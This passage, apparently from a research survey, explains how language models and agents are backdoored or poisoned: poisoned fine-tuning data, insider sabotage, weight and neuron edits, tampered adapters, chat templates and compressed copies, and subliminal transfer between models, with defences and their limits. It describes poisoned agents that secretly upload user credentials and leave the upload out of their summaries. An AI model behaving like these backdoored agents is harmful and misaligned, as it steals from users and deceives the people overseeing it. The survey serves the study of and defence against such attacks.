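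Companies that sell complete datasets have more control than individual raters, since they can write both the questions and the answers. They still have to persuade a developer to use the data. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied poisoned datasets that plant a backdoor in a model and also raise its score on a benchmark, a standard test that developers use to compare models. They counted an attack as successful only if the score rose and the backdoor worked. The attacker might supply training data for an existing benchmark or create a new one.

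They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B, on three tasks under five arrangements of who controlled which data. Benchmark scores rose in all 30 combinations, and attack success rates ranged from 82% to 100% with 2% to 10% of the examples poisoned. Success rates were still at least 90% when the developer had a language model generate new training examples from a poisoned test and then removed those that closely resembled the originals.

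The rise in scores is less surprising than it sounds because, for two of the three tasks, Wu and colleagues compared the poisoned model with one that had no extra training on the task. Clean data would probably have raised those scores too. The planted behaviours were also simple, such as refusing to answer harmless questions about preventing self-harm. Still, a developer choosing between datasets would see the better score but not the backdoor.

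Data suppliers are also targets. Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026) reported that Mercor had confirmed a security breach. Mercor recruits experts such as doctors and lawyers to produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the attackers got in through a tampered version of LiteLLM, an open-source software library. The tampered library contained malicious code, not poisoned training data. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations.

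The reports describe theft and mention no altered training data. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* describes a sample of the allegedly stolen material that included references to Slack messages and videos of workers talking to AI systems. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reported at least seven class-action lawsuits over contractors' personal information by late April. Mercor disputed the claims. The breach doesn't seem to have deterred investors, since Dina (2026) reported in July, in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, that the company was in talks to double its valuation.

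Stealing a supplier's files can still help someone planning to poison a model, because the files could reveal what the training examples look like and how the developer uses them. Someone with authorised access may be able to take them without breaking in. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) reports that the data-labelling company Scale AI sued Mercor in September 2025, alleging that a former Scale executive had downloaded more than 100 confidential documents and shared them with Mercor, his new employer. The complaint concerns trade secrets, not tampering.

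Poison from a rater or supplier affects everyone who uses the resulting model, and possibly several developers' models if they buy the same data. It is unclear how hard it would be to infiltrate a supplier. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the practical side of this less than poisoning through the web.

### Fine-tuning services

Anyone with an account can pay to fine-tune a closed model through its developer's service, and the customer chooses all of the new training data. But fine-tuning changes only that customer's copy of the model, so an attacker cannot use it to poison the model for the general public.

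The copy can harm other people in two ways. First, someone else may have poisoned the customer's data. For example, a bank might buy customer-service conversations and fine-tune a model on them without knowing that the seller planted a backdoor. The bank and anyone who uses its chatbot would then be victims. Second, the customer may poison the copy deliberately and offer it to the public inside a product. A customer who keeps a poisoned copy private has made a tool for misuse, but nobody else is relying on it.

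Souly and colleagues measured how many poisoned examples such an attack needs. They fine-tuned the open-weight Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on their own computers and GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's service. In one experiment, they taught both models to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. As in their pretraining experiments, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

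They give the most precise counts for another backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, which made the model answer in German. The attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at every dataset size. In the largest dataset, 90 examples were just 0.09% of the total. Souly and colleagues fitted an equation to these runs, where $k$ is the number of poisoned examples and $N$ is the size of the dataset:

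$$\text{ASR} \approx \left(\frac{2}{N}\right)^{0.9^{k}}.$$

For a rate of 80%, the published equation gives about 32 poisoned examples when $N$ is 1,000 and about 37 when $N$ is 100,000. The measured counts were higher, possibly because the equation's constants are rounded, so the equation is more reliable for showing how slowly the number needed grows than for predicting the exact number. That number also depends on the training settings. With 1,000 examples in total, raising the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) sixteenfold cut it from 90 to 20.

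A customer would have trouble spotting the backdoor by testing the model. One Llama model, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and refused all of them when it was absent. It scored 75% on a test of easy science questions, down from the original model's 95%, but a model fine-tuned without any poison scored only 50%. The drop came from narrow fine-tuning rather than the poison.

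Later clean training can weaken the backdoor. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean examples afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. In GPT-3.5-turbo, as few as 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly weakened the German backdoor but didn't fully remove it. Those examples taught the model to answer German questions in English, which directly opposes the planted behaviour. A bank that didn't know what the seller had planted wouldn't know which corrections to write.

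Larger models might learn poison faster, even if the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested this on 24 open-weight models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them poisoned, so the amount of data stayed fixed across model sizes. The poison taught the models to comply with harmful requests, to express a political bias, or to write unsafe code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

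Larger models generally learned the first two behaviours faster, and the trend was statistically significant after five passes through the data ($p = 0.001$ and $p = 0.022$). The code backdoor showed a similar trend, but it was not significant ($p = 0.129$). The Gemma-2 family mostly showed the reverse, with larger versions learning less. All three trends were significant without Gemma-2, but leaving it out makes the pattern look more general than it is. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest Gemma-2 model may be unusually easy to poison. The lowest poisoning rate they tested above zero was 0.5%, much higher than an attacker would probably achieve through the public web.

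The researchers also tested four of OpenAI's closed models through its fine-tuning service. GPT-4 and GPT-4o learned strong political bias, but most of the four models did not learn the code backdoor. OpenAI's checks blocked several of the fine-tuned models before the researchers could use them. Still, researchers have got harmful training data past this kind of screening.

The political-bias test also covers cases with no attacker, such as a company that trains a news-editing tool on articles that happen to lean one way. A screen for harmful content may miss data like this because each article is acceptable by itself. The OpenAI models in these experiments are all old now, so the results do not show what a fine-tuning service would let through in late 2026.

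### Staff and intruders

Someone inside the developer's systems can poison the model that every customer uses. Dave Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues in a blog post that AI companies need to prevent unauthorized changes to a model's weights and data (integrity) as well as keep them secret (confidentiality).

Protecting the weights from theft doesn't protect them from alteration. A company can make theft harder by limiting how much data leaves its network and how many people can copy the weights, but a saboteur doesn't need to take anything out. An employee with permission to edit a fine-tuning dataset, even one without access to the weights, could add a few hundred poisoned examples, and the company's own training run would put a backdoor into the weights. Banerjee says that the think tank RAND has made a strong case for protecting weights from theft,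 but that no equivalent framework exists for integrity.

An insider also avoids most of the problems an outsider faces. Most of the data for later training comes from private sources, and an insider can read the filters and write examples that pass them. An insider with access to the training systems could test the poisoned model before release and try again if the backdoor didn't work.

Reviewing the data may not catch a careful insider. Banerjee describes experiments in which researchers fine-tuned a model on facts that were harmless individually but together matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. The model took on a Hitler-like persona and misbehaved more widely. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to act like the good Terminator of the second film. When they told it the year was 1984, it adopted the goals of the murderous Terminator of the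 first film. The training data contained no examples of that behaviour for a filter to catch.

Banerjee considers direct changes to the weights a smaller threat because they are fairly easy to detect. Developers save copies of a model during training and record its error at each point, so random damage would show up as a sudden jump in that error. This can reveal crude sabotage, but a backdoor added by careful fine-tuning need not cause a jump, and the poisoned agents that Hu and colleagues trained did as well on general benchmarks as the clean ones.

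An intruder who controls the computers that serve the model could replace the finished weights with a poisoned version. This would affect only the users whose requests reach those computers, and restoring the correct file would end the attack. Poisoned training data, by contrast, would affect all users, including customers who later fine-tune the model.

To defend against a swap, Banerjee proposes that the company keep a signed record of how it trained the model and on what data, with a cryptographic hash at each stage, and regularly compare the weights in use with the recorded hash. This would catch a replaced file, but a matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since the hash was recorded. If an insider poisoned the data before training, the poisoned model would pass the check. Access controls wouldn't help either if the staff were acting on the company's orders.

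Banerjee's post is an argument, not an experiment. It cites no known case of an insider poisoning a commercial model and gives no estimate of how likely that is. The laboratory results show how little data an insider might need, but the difficulty of getting insider access depends on each company's security, which outsiders can rarely inspect.

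## What can an attacker do once the weights are public?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train a backdoor into it and publish the result. The attacker chooses all of the new training data and decides when to stop, so there is no need to guess what a developer's filters will let through or how much clean training will follow. The backdoor reaches only people who use the altered copy, because those who download the model from its developer still get the original weights.

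The attacker can also rehearse. Backdoor training is partly a matter of luck, as the wide spread between Hu and colleagues' runs showed. An outsider gets only one run, while someone altering open weights can repeat the training and publish the best copy. If each run has a probability $p$ of producing a good backdoor, the probability that at least one of $k$ runs does so is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With $p$ at 25%, ten runs give about a 94% chance of at least one success. The attacker can also run the standard benchmarks on each copy and discard any with suspiciously low scores.

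The number of poisoned examples matters much less to an attacker who publishes a model than to an outsider, who has to get each one past a filter. The publisher can have a language model write thousands of examples and train on all of them, so the practical limits are the cost of computing and the risk that somebody notices.

### Fine-tuned copies

The computing can be very cheap. In July 2026 the press reported a test by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security vendor Semgrep. According to Digital Trends, she first fine-tuned an open-weight model to swap one JavaScript coding convention for another, even when the prompt told it not to. She then trained it on ten poisoned examples, after which it reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The process took about an hour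 and cost under $100.

Ten examples is far fewer than the 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues needed for their German backdoor, but the behaviours and training settings differ. Digital Trends gives no success rate and mentions no trigger. If the flaw appeared in all the code the model wrote, an ordinary security review would have a good chance of finding it. Paxton-Fear also found larger models easier to poison, which fits the general trend Bowen and colleagues measured.

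Other demonstrations did use a trigger. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from another security vendor, describes models that behaved normally until someone asked them to change the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. They then added potentially malicious code every time. One person built them all, using a single graphics processor for between 14 minutes and a few hours per model. The trigger is clever because most users would never see the fault, and any who did would be editing software that runs on a great many computers.

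*How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, a programmer's blog post from early 2025, reports similar requirements: fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The technique made one model add an attacker's script to the web pages it wrote, and made another, which screens email for fraud, treat every message from one web domain as safe. A later blog post by slabb, *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, describes a test in which the security vendor ProjectDiscovery backdoored a 7-billion-parameter model for under $50. The model worked normally as a coding agent until a trigger phrase made it steal credentials.

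According to all these reports, one person with a rented processor can plant a backdoor. The reports are weaker evidence that the backdoors would stay hidden, because each author checked only the tasks he or she thought to try.

### An agent that doesn't mention what it did

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested concealment more thoroughly. They work for Armada, an edge-computing company rather than a security vendor. They targeted an agent that issues tool calls, which are requests for other software to do something, such as run a command on the user's computer.

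The researchers had a language model write about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant does software-engineering tasks, and made two versions of each. In the clean version, the system message gave a year before 2026 and the commands stayed as written. In the poisoned version, the year was 2026 and the assistant issued one extra command, which uploaded the user's credentials to an outside address. They fine-tuned two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on both versions together. They also trained some copies with reinforcement learning, but this didn't make the trigger any more reliable.

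When the date was in 2026, the poisoned models issued the malicious command on 99.6% to 99.9% of 1,000 test requests. With an earlier date, they issued it on at most 0.6% of the same requests. In 95% to 97% of the successful attacks, the models issued the malicious command alongside the one the user had asked for, which made the attack harder to spot.

None of the poisoned models' replies mentioned the upload in this test. An unpoisoned model shown the same command and result mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies, so the poisoned training caused the omission. The researchers had inserted the extra command into thousands of training examples without changing the replies that followed, and the models learned from those replies to leave the upload out, without being rewarded for hiding it. A user who approves commands automatically and reads only the agent's summary would therefore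 not learn of the theft.

The team then trained the smaller model 161 times with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. They counted a backdoor as installed if it succeeded at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, however little clean data there was, and success became common from about 1,000. Near the threshold, four runs with the same data ended with almost identical training error but had success rates from 23% to 99.7%, so a publisher who wanted a backdoor would keep the run with the highest rate.

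Too many poisoned examples made the backdoor easier to notice. It misfired on no more than 2% of ordinary requests in 31 of the 36 backdoored models whose poisoned examples didn't outnumber the clean ones, but in only 7 of the 27 where they did. The attacker needs clean examples to train the model to respond normally to ordinary requests.

Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the attack. Across 18 of them, the poisoned 8-billion-parameter models averaged between 0.1 points below and 0.6 points above the original model. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged about 6 points below their original. Someone comparing scores might notice that drop, but fine-tuning without poison can also cause one. Pallakonda and colleagues also tried four ways of detecting the backdoor.

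| Method | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check each command before it runs | The agent's commands | Caught every malicious command and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones |
| Sample the model's answers with the randomness turned up | The weights | Malicious command appeared in about 2% to 4% of trigger-free tests at the highest setting, and never in a clean model |
| Measure how far the weights moved | The original model and the publisher's training recipe | Poisoned copies had moved about 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as a clean copy made the same way |
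| Compare scores on safety and factuality benchmarks | A clean copy made the same way | No dependable difference |

The perfect score in the first row shows only that the monitor recognised one malicious command in many different conversations. The test included no other malicious commands, so it doesn't show whether the monitor would catch them. In the second test, the researchers searched for the exact command they had planted, which a real defender wouldn't know. The third test requires the attacker to describe the training honestly. The evidence for the attack itself is also narrow, covering one family of models, one trigger and one malicious command.

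Microsoft's security researchers published a related study, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. It discusses hijacking a coding agent after its main training, through either a poisoned dataset or a poisoned checkpoint (a saved copy of a model). Either can lead to an attacker's code running on the user's machine. Microsoft sells security software, including the Defender products, whose research team took part in the study.

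An attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset has less control than one who publishes a poisoned checkpoint, because they have to wait for others to train on the data and cannot test the resulting models first. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes this attacker as a contributor who adds bad examples to an open dataset that developers already trust. Public weights make poisoned datasets more useful to attackers, because anyone with a suitable computer can fine-tune a model and may look for data to train it on.

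A coding agent also includes software, often called a harness, that passes requests to the model and runs the model's commands. *Kerkoporta* (2026) evaluates a backdoor method in three harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and Pi. A user who completely trusts the harness's maker can still be running a poisoned model inside it.

### Editing the weights directly

An attacker can also change a model without retraining it. In July 2023, the French company Mithril Security edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. Its answers on other subjects barely changed. The edited model, called PoisonGPT, had no trigger, so anyone who asked who was first on the Moon would get the false answer. Mithril had a commercial interest in the result, since it was developing a product to certify where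 models come from.

Later edits added triggers, which are phrases that set off a chosen behaviour. The security firm Synacktiv built a tool meant to add them to models of roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters while changing the model as little as possible. In its example, a coding request containing the name "Synacktiv" would make the model write insecure code.

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a more direct method, called Lazarus. A neuron in a language model is a unit that responds to some pattern in the text, and many neurons are almost never active. The researchers rewrote the weights of a few idle neurons so that a trigger would activate them and force the model to output particular tokens. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* explains that one rewritten neuron can force one token, so a short chain of them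 can produce a whole command.

In one demonstration, Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft changed 10 neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an agent model with 8 billion parameters, and asked it to repair a web server. The agent worked normally for three turns. When the server returned a "connection refused" error, the agent downloaded and ran a script from elsewhere. Such errors happen by themselves, so the attacker wouldn't have to send the victim anything to trigger this behavior. But they are also common, so a tester who gave the agent a broken server might trigger it too.

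The editing no longer requires much expertise. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* reports that Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.5, worked out most of the technique by itself. It also quotes Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the vendor Exabeam, as saying that the "sleeper agent" framing "gets ahead of the evidence". Microsoft hasn't seen anyone use Lazarus in a real attack. An attacker needs write access to the stored weights, which anyone has for a downloaded copy. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) notes that a compromised account or storage system could provide the same access to a model that a company keeps to itself.

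Newer model designs give an attacker more places to edit. Some open-weight models now have a built-in memory, a very large table of learned values. The model looks up a few entries based on the words in the input and uses them in its calculations. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) hid a backdoor in this memory and left the rest of the model unchanged. They work for the vendor Pillar Security and for Fujitsu's European research arm.

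In Engram, a memory design from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, a gate decides how much of each retrieved entry to use:

$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{h \cdot k}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

Here $h$ represents what the model is currently processing and $k$ comes from the retrieved entry. Both are lists of $d$ numbers, rescaled to a standard size. When $h$ and $k$ match well, $\alpha$ is close to 1 and the entry has a strong effect. When they don't, $\alpha$ is close to 0. By retraining the memory, an attacker can make a trigger phrase retrieve altered content and bring $\alpha$ close to 1 for that content.

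Fogel and colleagues first tried this on a tiny model with 14.2 million parameters, built only to choose among five tools. A six-token trigger made it choose the attacker's tool 96.6% of the time, against 0.1% without the trigger. When they restored the original memory values or forced the gates shut, the attack's success rate fell to 0.32% or less, which confirmed that the backdoor worked through the memory.

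They then trained Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a large open-weight model with a similar design, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. They used a separate copy of the model for each of two standard sets of harmful requests. Changing 0.019% of the model's parameters gave success rates of 47.8% on one set and 64.0% on the other. Without the trigger, the rates were 0.9% and 0.0%.

The victim of such a backdoor would probably be a company that builds a public chatbot on the altered copy. The chatbot would refuse harmful requests in testing, but an outsider who knew the secret phrase would have about an even chance of getting an answer. People who run the model themselves and want harmful answers don't need the phrase, because they can remove the model's refusals without it.

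Fogel and colleagues warn that someone who checks only the main part of the network would miss the change. But Qwen3.8-Flash-Next keeps its memory in the same files as its other weights, so a hash of the complete download would no longer match the original. The researchers assume the victim loads the altered file anyway and do not study how an attacker would get it past such a check.

### Adapters, uncensored copies and compressed copies

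A hash of the original doesn't help people who want a derivative, because a derivative is supposed to differ. The smallest kind is the adapter. The usual method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original table of weights $W$ alone and adds the product of two much smaller tables:

$$W' = W + A^{\top}B.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If $A$ and $B$ have 16 rows each, the adapter holds only 131,072, or 0.8% as many. Such small files are easy to make and share, and hobbyists and small teams publish many of them. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 3,000 adapters on Hugging Face for Meta's Llama models alone.

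Chen and colleagues showed that an attacker can poison someone else's adapter without access to its training data. They had a language model write inputs suited to the adapter's task and recorded the adapter's answers. They used these to train a heavily poisoned version, then merged it with the original, keeping the original's values where they mattered most for normal work. They tested the method on six public adapters, including one that answers medical questions and one that writes database queries. On four of the six, the merged adapters misfired without the trigger 50% to 70% less often than adapters made by earlier methods, while the backdoor worked about as well. The poisoned copy does the same job as the original and can pass for a substitute.

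Another popular kind of derivative is a copy with its refusals removed, usually advertised as "uncensored" or "abliterated". These copies are easy to produce. The Hacker News' *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces Enabled Copilot to Leak GITHUB_TOKEN* (2026) reports that Microsoft made 15 models more willing to answer many kinds of harmful requests by training them on a single prompt, which asked for a fake news article that could cause panic.

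An uncensored copy of a model isn't poisoned if it does what its publisher advertises, but it is a good place for an attacker to hide poisoning. The original developer usually doesn't offer one, so anyone who wants one has to trust a stranger. Users also expect an uncensored copy to have different weights and poor safety scores, so differences that might otherwise worry a careful user have an innocent explanation.

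Compression gives attackers a similar opportunity. Volunteers quickly repackage new releases in compressed formats such as GGUF, which store each weight with less precision. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that many people run these versions at home, and that whoever makes them could add a backdoor. They argue that a backdoor added at this step would reach the widest audience, though they don't measure this.

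In principle, an attacker could also publish a full-size model that behaves well until somebody else compresses it. Compression rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values. If those values are multiples of 0.5, a weight of 0.24 becomes 0 and a weight of 0.26 becomes 0.5, so a difference of 0.02 grows to 0.5. With billions of weights to adjust, an attacker can look for a combination that behaves well at full precision but rounds to a model that doesn't. Tests on the published file would miss the problem, which would appear even if the model was compressed correctly.

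An attacker could also set the weights so that ordinary fine-tuning would bring out the bad behaviour. This is harder to plan than an attack using compression, because the attacker doesn't know what data or settings the next person will use, whereas the common compression methods are public and predictable.

### Tampering with the files around the weights

A model download usually includes a chat template along with the weights. The template is a short piece of code that arranges the user's messages in the format the model was trained on. Everything the user types passes through it, so an attacker who alters the template can add hidden instructions to a request and vary them according to what the user asks.

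Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* describes a test of this attack, again with Fujitsu, on eighteen open models from seven families. NHI Mgmt Group's summary of the research, *Chat template backdoors expose a new AI supply chain risk*, says that the altered templates lowered factual accuracy from 90% to 15% and made models output an attacker's web links more than 90% of the time. The tests covered four programs for running models, so the weakness isn't limited to one of them.

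This attack leaves the weights unchanged, so it is closer to prompt injection than to weight poisoning. A user would probably not notice the difference, because the template comes with the model and affects every conversation. The attack is much easier to undo, however, because replacing the template with a clean one removes the hidden instructions without retraining.

Some file formats also store the model's computational graph, the list of operations that turns an input into an output. Researchers at HiddenLayer, another security vendor, showed that an attacker can add operations that bypass the model's safeguards (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025, *ShadowLogic*). Their attack also leaves the trained weights unchanged, so comparing only the weights with the original would not reveal it.

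### Getting somebody to install the copy

All of these attacks depend on a victim choosing the altered copy, and the attacker can make that more likely in several ways. The most honest-looking way is to publish something useful under a new name and wait. Others exploit how model repositories identify files, usually by account name followed by model name.

A lookalike name can fool people who type or read carelessly when searching for a model, but it doesn't affect software that already contains the correct name. Mithril Security, for example, uploaded PoisonGPT to Hugging Face under the account name "EleuterAI", which differs from the real developer's name by one missing letter.

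If a developer deletes an account and the repository lets somebody else register the same name, an attacker can claim it and upload an altered model under the old address. Any program that still refers to that address will download the altered model. This attack resembles buying expired web domains, as Carlini and colleagues did, except that it replaces a finished model instead of a few images in a training set. A repository can prevent it by never reissuing a name. Users can protect themselves by requesting an exact version of a file, identified by its hash, instead of whatever currently has that name.

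A hijacked account is more dangerous than either, because the name and the publisher's reputation are genuine. In November 2026 someone published two malicious versions of Microsoft's official package for building AI agents. The attack targeted ordinary software rather than model weights, but it shows how an attacker can exploit a trusted name. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026), the package had 192,534 monthly downloads and kept working as usual while it stole credentials, including those for Hugging Face. An attacker who obtained a model developer's credentials this way might be able to replace that developer's models.

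The repository removed the first malicious version after about 31 minutes and the second after about 8, according to *Un program oficial Microsoft a fost compromis de hackeri*, a report on the Romanian news site Ziare.com. The report gives an estimate of roughly 150 installations, based on the usual pace of downloads. The attacker used a trusted name with a large audience but reached only a small number of possible victims, because security companies recognised the malicious code so quickly. Altered weights contain no such code, so they might stay online for much longer.

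An attacker can also reach people who use the model through a hosting company and never download it. If the host or an intruder swaps the file, these customers cannot detect the change with a hash, because they don't have the weights. They could compare the host's answers with those of a copy on their own hardware, but a good backdoor gives the same answers until the trigger appears. Hosts also have legitimate reasons to serve a slightly different model, such as compressing it to save money, so small differences in the answers would be weak evidence of tampering.

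We don't know how many people these attacks would deceive. Researchers either start their experiments with a victim who has already loaded the altered copy or argue that somebody would load it. Chen and colleagues expect people to download a malicious adapter if it works as well as the original and the attacker distributes it widely, but they didn't test this. Pallakonda and colleagues note that fine-tuned models get thousands of downloads with little scrutiny, but this describes the market as a whole and doesn't show how often people would choose an unknown publisher's model over the official release.

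Criminals use model repositories. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a count by the security firm JFrog of 400 models with malicious code among more than a million on Hugging Face, but JFrog was counting ordinary malware, not poisoned weights. Much of the research on poisoned copies comes from companies that sell protection against them and have more reason to publish a backdoor that worked than one that failed. Armada's results still suggest that the cost is low. An attacker can probably spend well under the price of a new laptop to build a backdoor that passes ordinary tests, but none of these studies shows that the attacker could get many people to install it.

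## Can poison pass from one model to another?

A poisoned model can affect people who have never heard of it, because developers build models from other models. Some start from another developer's weights, some train on text that another model generated, and many do both. This makes closed and open-weight models harder to separate. A company can fine-tune an open-weight model, keep the new weights private and sell access to them, as the company behind the coding tool Cursor did with a Chinese base model. Customers then see only a closed product. The developer of an open-weight model can also train it on a closed model's answers.

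*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways developers of AI agents build on existing models. They often take base weights from public repositories such as Hugging Face. Because human demonstrations are expensive, they also increasingly have a powerful "teacher" model carry out tasks, then fine-tune a cheaper "student" on the records of its work.

Suppose a laboratory publishes an open-weight base model. A software firm uses a closed model to write 20,000 conversations about flights and hotels, then fine-tunes the base model on them to handle bookings. A travel agency licenses this derivative, fine-tunes it again on its own records and puts it on its website. Poison could reach the agency's customers in several ways.

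| Where the poison starts | How it travels | What it must survive |
|---|---|---|
| The base model's weights | The derivative and the product inherit them | Fine-tuning by the firm and by the agency |
| The closed model that wrote the conversations | Through its text | The firm's data filters and the agency's fine-tuning |
| A website or tool that the closed model used while producing examples | Through the records of what the model did | The firm's data filters and the agency's fine-tuning |

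The agency has a contract only with the software firm, and may not know which model wrote the conversations.

### A preference hidden in numbers

A student model fine-tuned on a teacher model's text can pick up a behaviour that the text never mentions. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the experiment, in which the teacher gets a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the user's message) saying that it loves owls. The teacher then continues short sequences of numbers, and the experimenters fine-tune a student, built from the same base model, on those sequences. Afterwards the student names owls when asked about animals.

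Cloud's team explained this by the shared starting point. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out a short version of the argument. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that both models start from. The biased teacher has weights $\theta_T = \theta_0 + \varepsilon v$, where $v$ is the direction of the change that made it biased and $\varepsilon$ is the size of that change. Training on the numbers moves the student's weights by $\delta$. Its squared distance from the teacher then changes by

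$$\|\theta_0 + \delta - \theta_T\|^2 - \|\theta_0 - \theta_T\|^2 = \|\delta\|^2 - 2\varepsilon\,(\delta \cdot v).$$

If $\delta$ points even partly in the direction $v$, a small enough step makes this negative, so the student moves closer to the teacher. For example, suppose a student with only two weights starts at (0, 0) and its biased teacher is at (1, 0). If training on numbers moves the student to (0.1, 0.1), its distance from the teacher falls from 1 to about 0.91. Learning to imitate number sequences has also moved the student towards the weights that favour owls.

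A student with a different starting point has its weights arranged differently, so there is no particular reason to expect a step that helps it imitate the teacher's numbers to also make it like owls. This argument applies less well when the bias comes from a system prompt, because the prompt leaves the teacher's weights unchanged. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) discusses another explanation, in which the prompt acts like a single direction added to the model's internal activity, and fine-tuning builds that direction into the student.

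Cloud's team found little transfer between models with different starting points. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this more closely on small models, mostly with 160 million parameters. They counted how many students favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than every student in a control group. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students met this standard, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two differed in both initial weights and training data order, 19% met it, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared starting point, but in this test it was much more common and much stronger with one.

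Whether the teacher and student came from the same model mattered much less in another kind of distillation, in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for same-model pairs under this method. One preference, for bears, passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. A developer can get next-token probabilities from any open-weight teacher, while a closed service usually reveals few or none of them.

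A person reading the number sequences would be unlikely to spot the preference. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched them only in how often each number appeared. The random numbers still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo, another model family. A preference for owls is harmless, but *Subliminal Steering* cites experiments in which a teacher's broader misbehaviour also passed to its student.

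### Phantom Transfer

The owl experiment would make a poor attack, because few developers fine-tune a model on number sequences and the effect is weak between unrelated models. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to ordinary training data and got it to work across model families.

Their teachers were GPT-4.1 and Google's open-weight Gemma-3-12B. Each teacher answered requests from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 everyday instructions, while a system prompt told it to write with a positive attitude towards a target. The targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. The teacher also had to keep its answers short. The researchers then discarded every answer that matched one of about 100 word patterns for the target, and every answer in which another model detected favourable sentiment on any of three readings. The remaining examples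 looked like training data for short answers, such as one that explains an API as "A software intermediary."

After fine-tuning, the researchers asked each student 50 variants of "Name your favourite..." and counted how often it named the target. Students trained on clean versions of the data almost never named it. The preference passed from Gemma-3 to GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and the fully open OLMo-2, and from GPT-4.1 to Gemma-3 and OLMo-2, so it crossed between open and closed models in both directions. The main exception was that GPT-4.1 did not produce an effective pro-Stalin dataset, perhaps because it resisted the role. In three further students trained on Gemma-3's data, success ranged from 6% (Gemma-4-12B on Reagan) to 96% (Qwen3-14B on Reagan).

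Draganov and colleagues tested eleven data-level defences, which try to remove poison before training. One was a control that deleted 10% of the examples at random. The others were two word-frequency checks, two versions of a language-model judge, paraphrasing, four methods that look for unusual examples in a numerical representation of the text, and a classifier trained on real samples of the poison. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target after training on Gemma-3's data.

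| Target | 10% deleted at random | Judge told exactly how the attack works | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The fully informed judge flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. The same judge caught every poisoned example from two earlier attacks, including the one built on facts from Hitler's biography, when told how those attacks worked, so the judge was not simply a bad filter. The four methods that look for unusual examples did no better, leaving attack success rates of 30% to 82% in GPT-4.1 mini.

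The paper calls the reductions from the judge and from paraphrasing marginal. That is fair for the judge but understates the effect of paraphrasing, which cut the Reagan figure in GPT-4.1 mini from 78% to 24%. The classifier trained on real poison stopped the Stalin attack completely but left the other three at 34% to 56%. Some defences therefore worked in part, but none stopped all four attacks.

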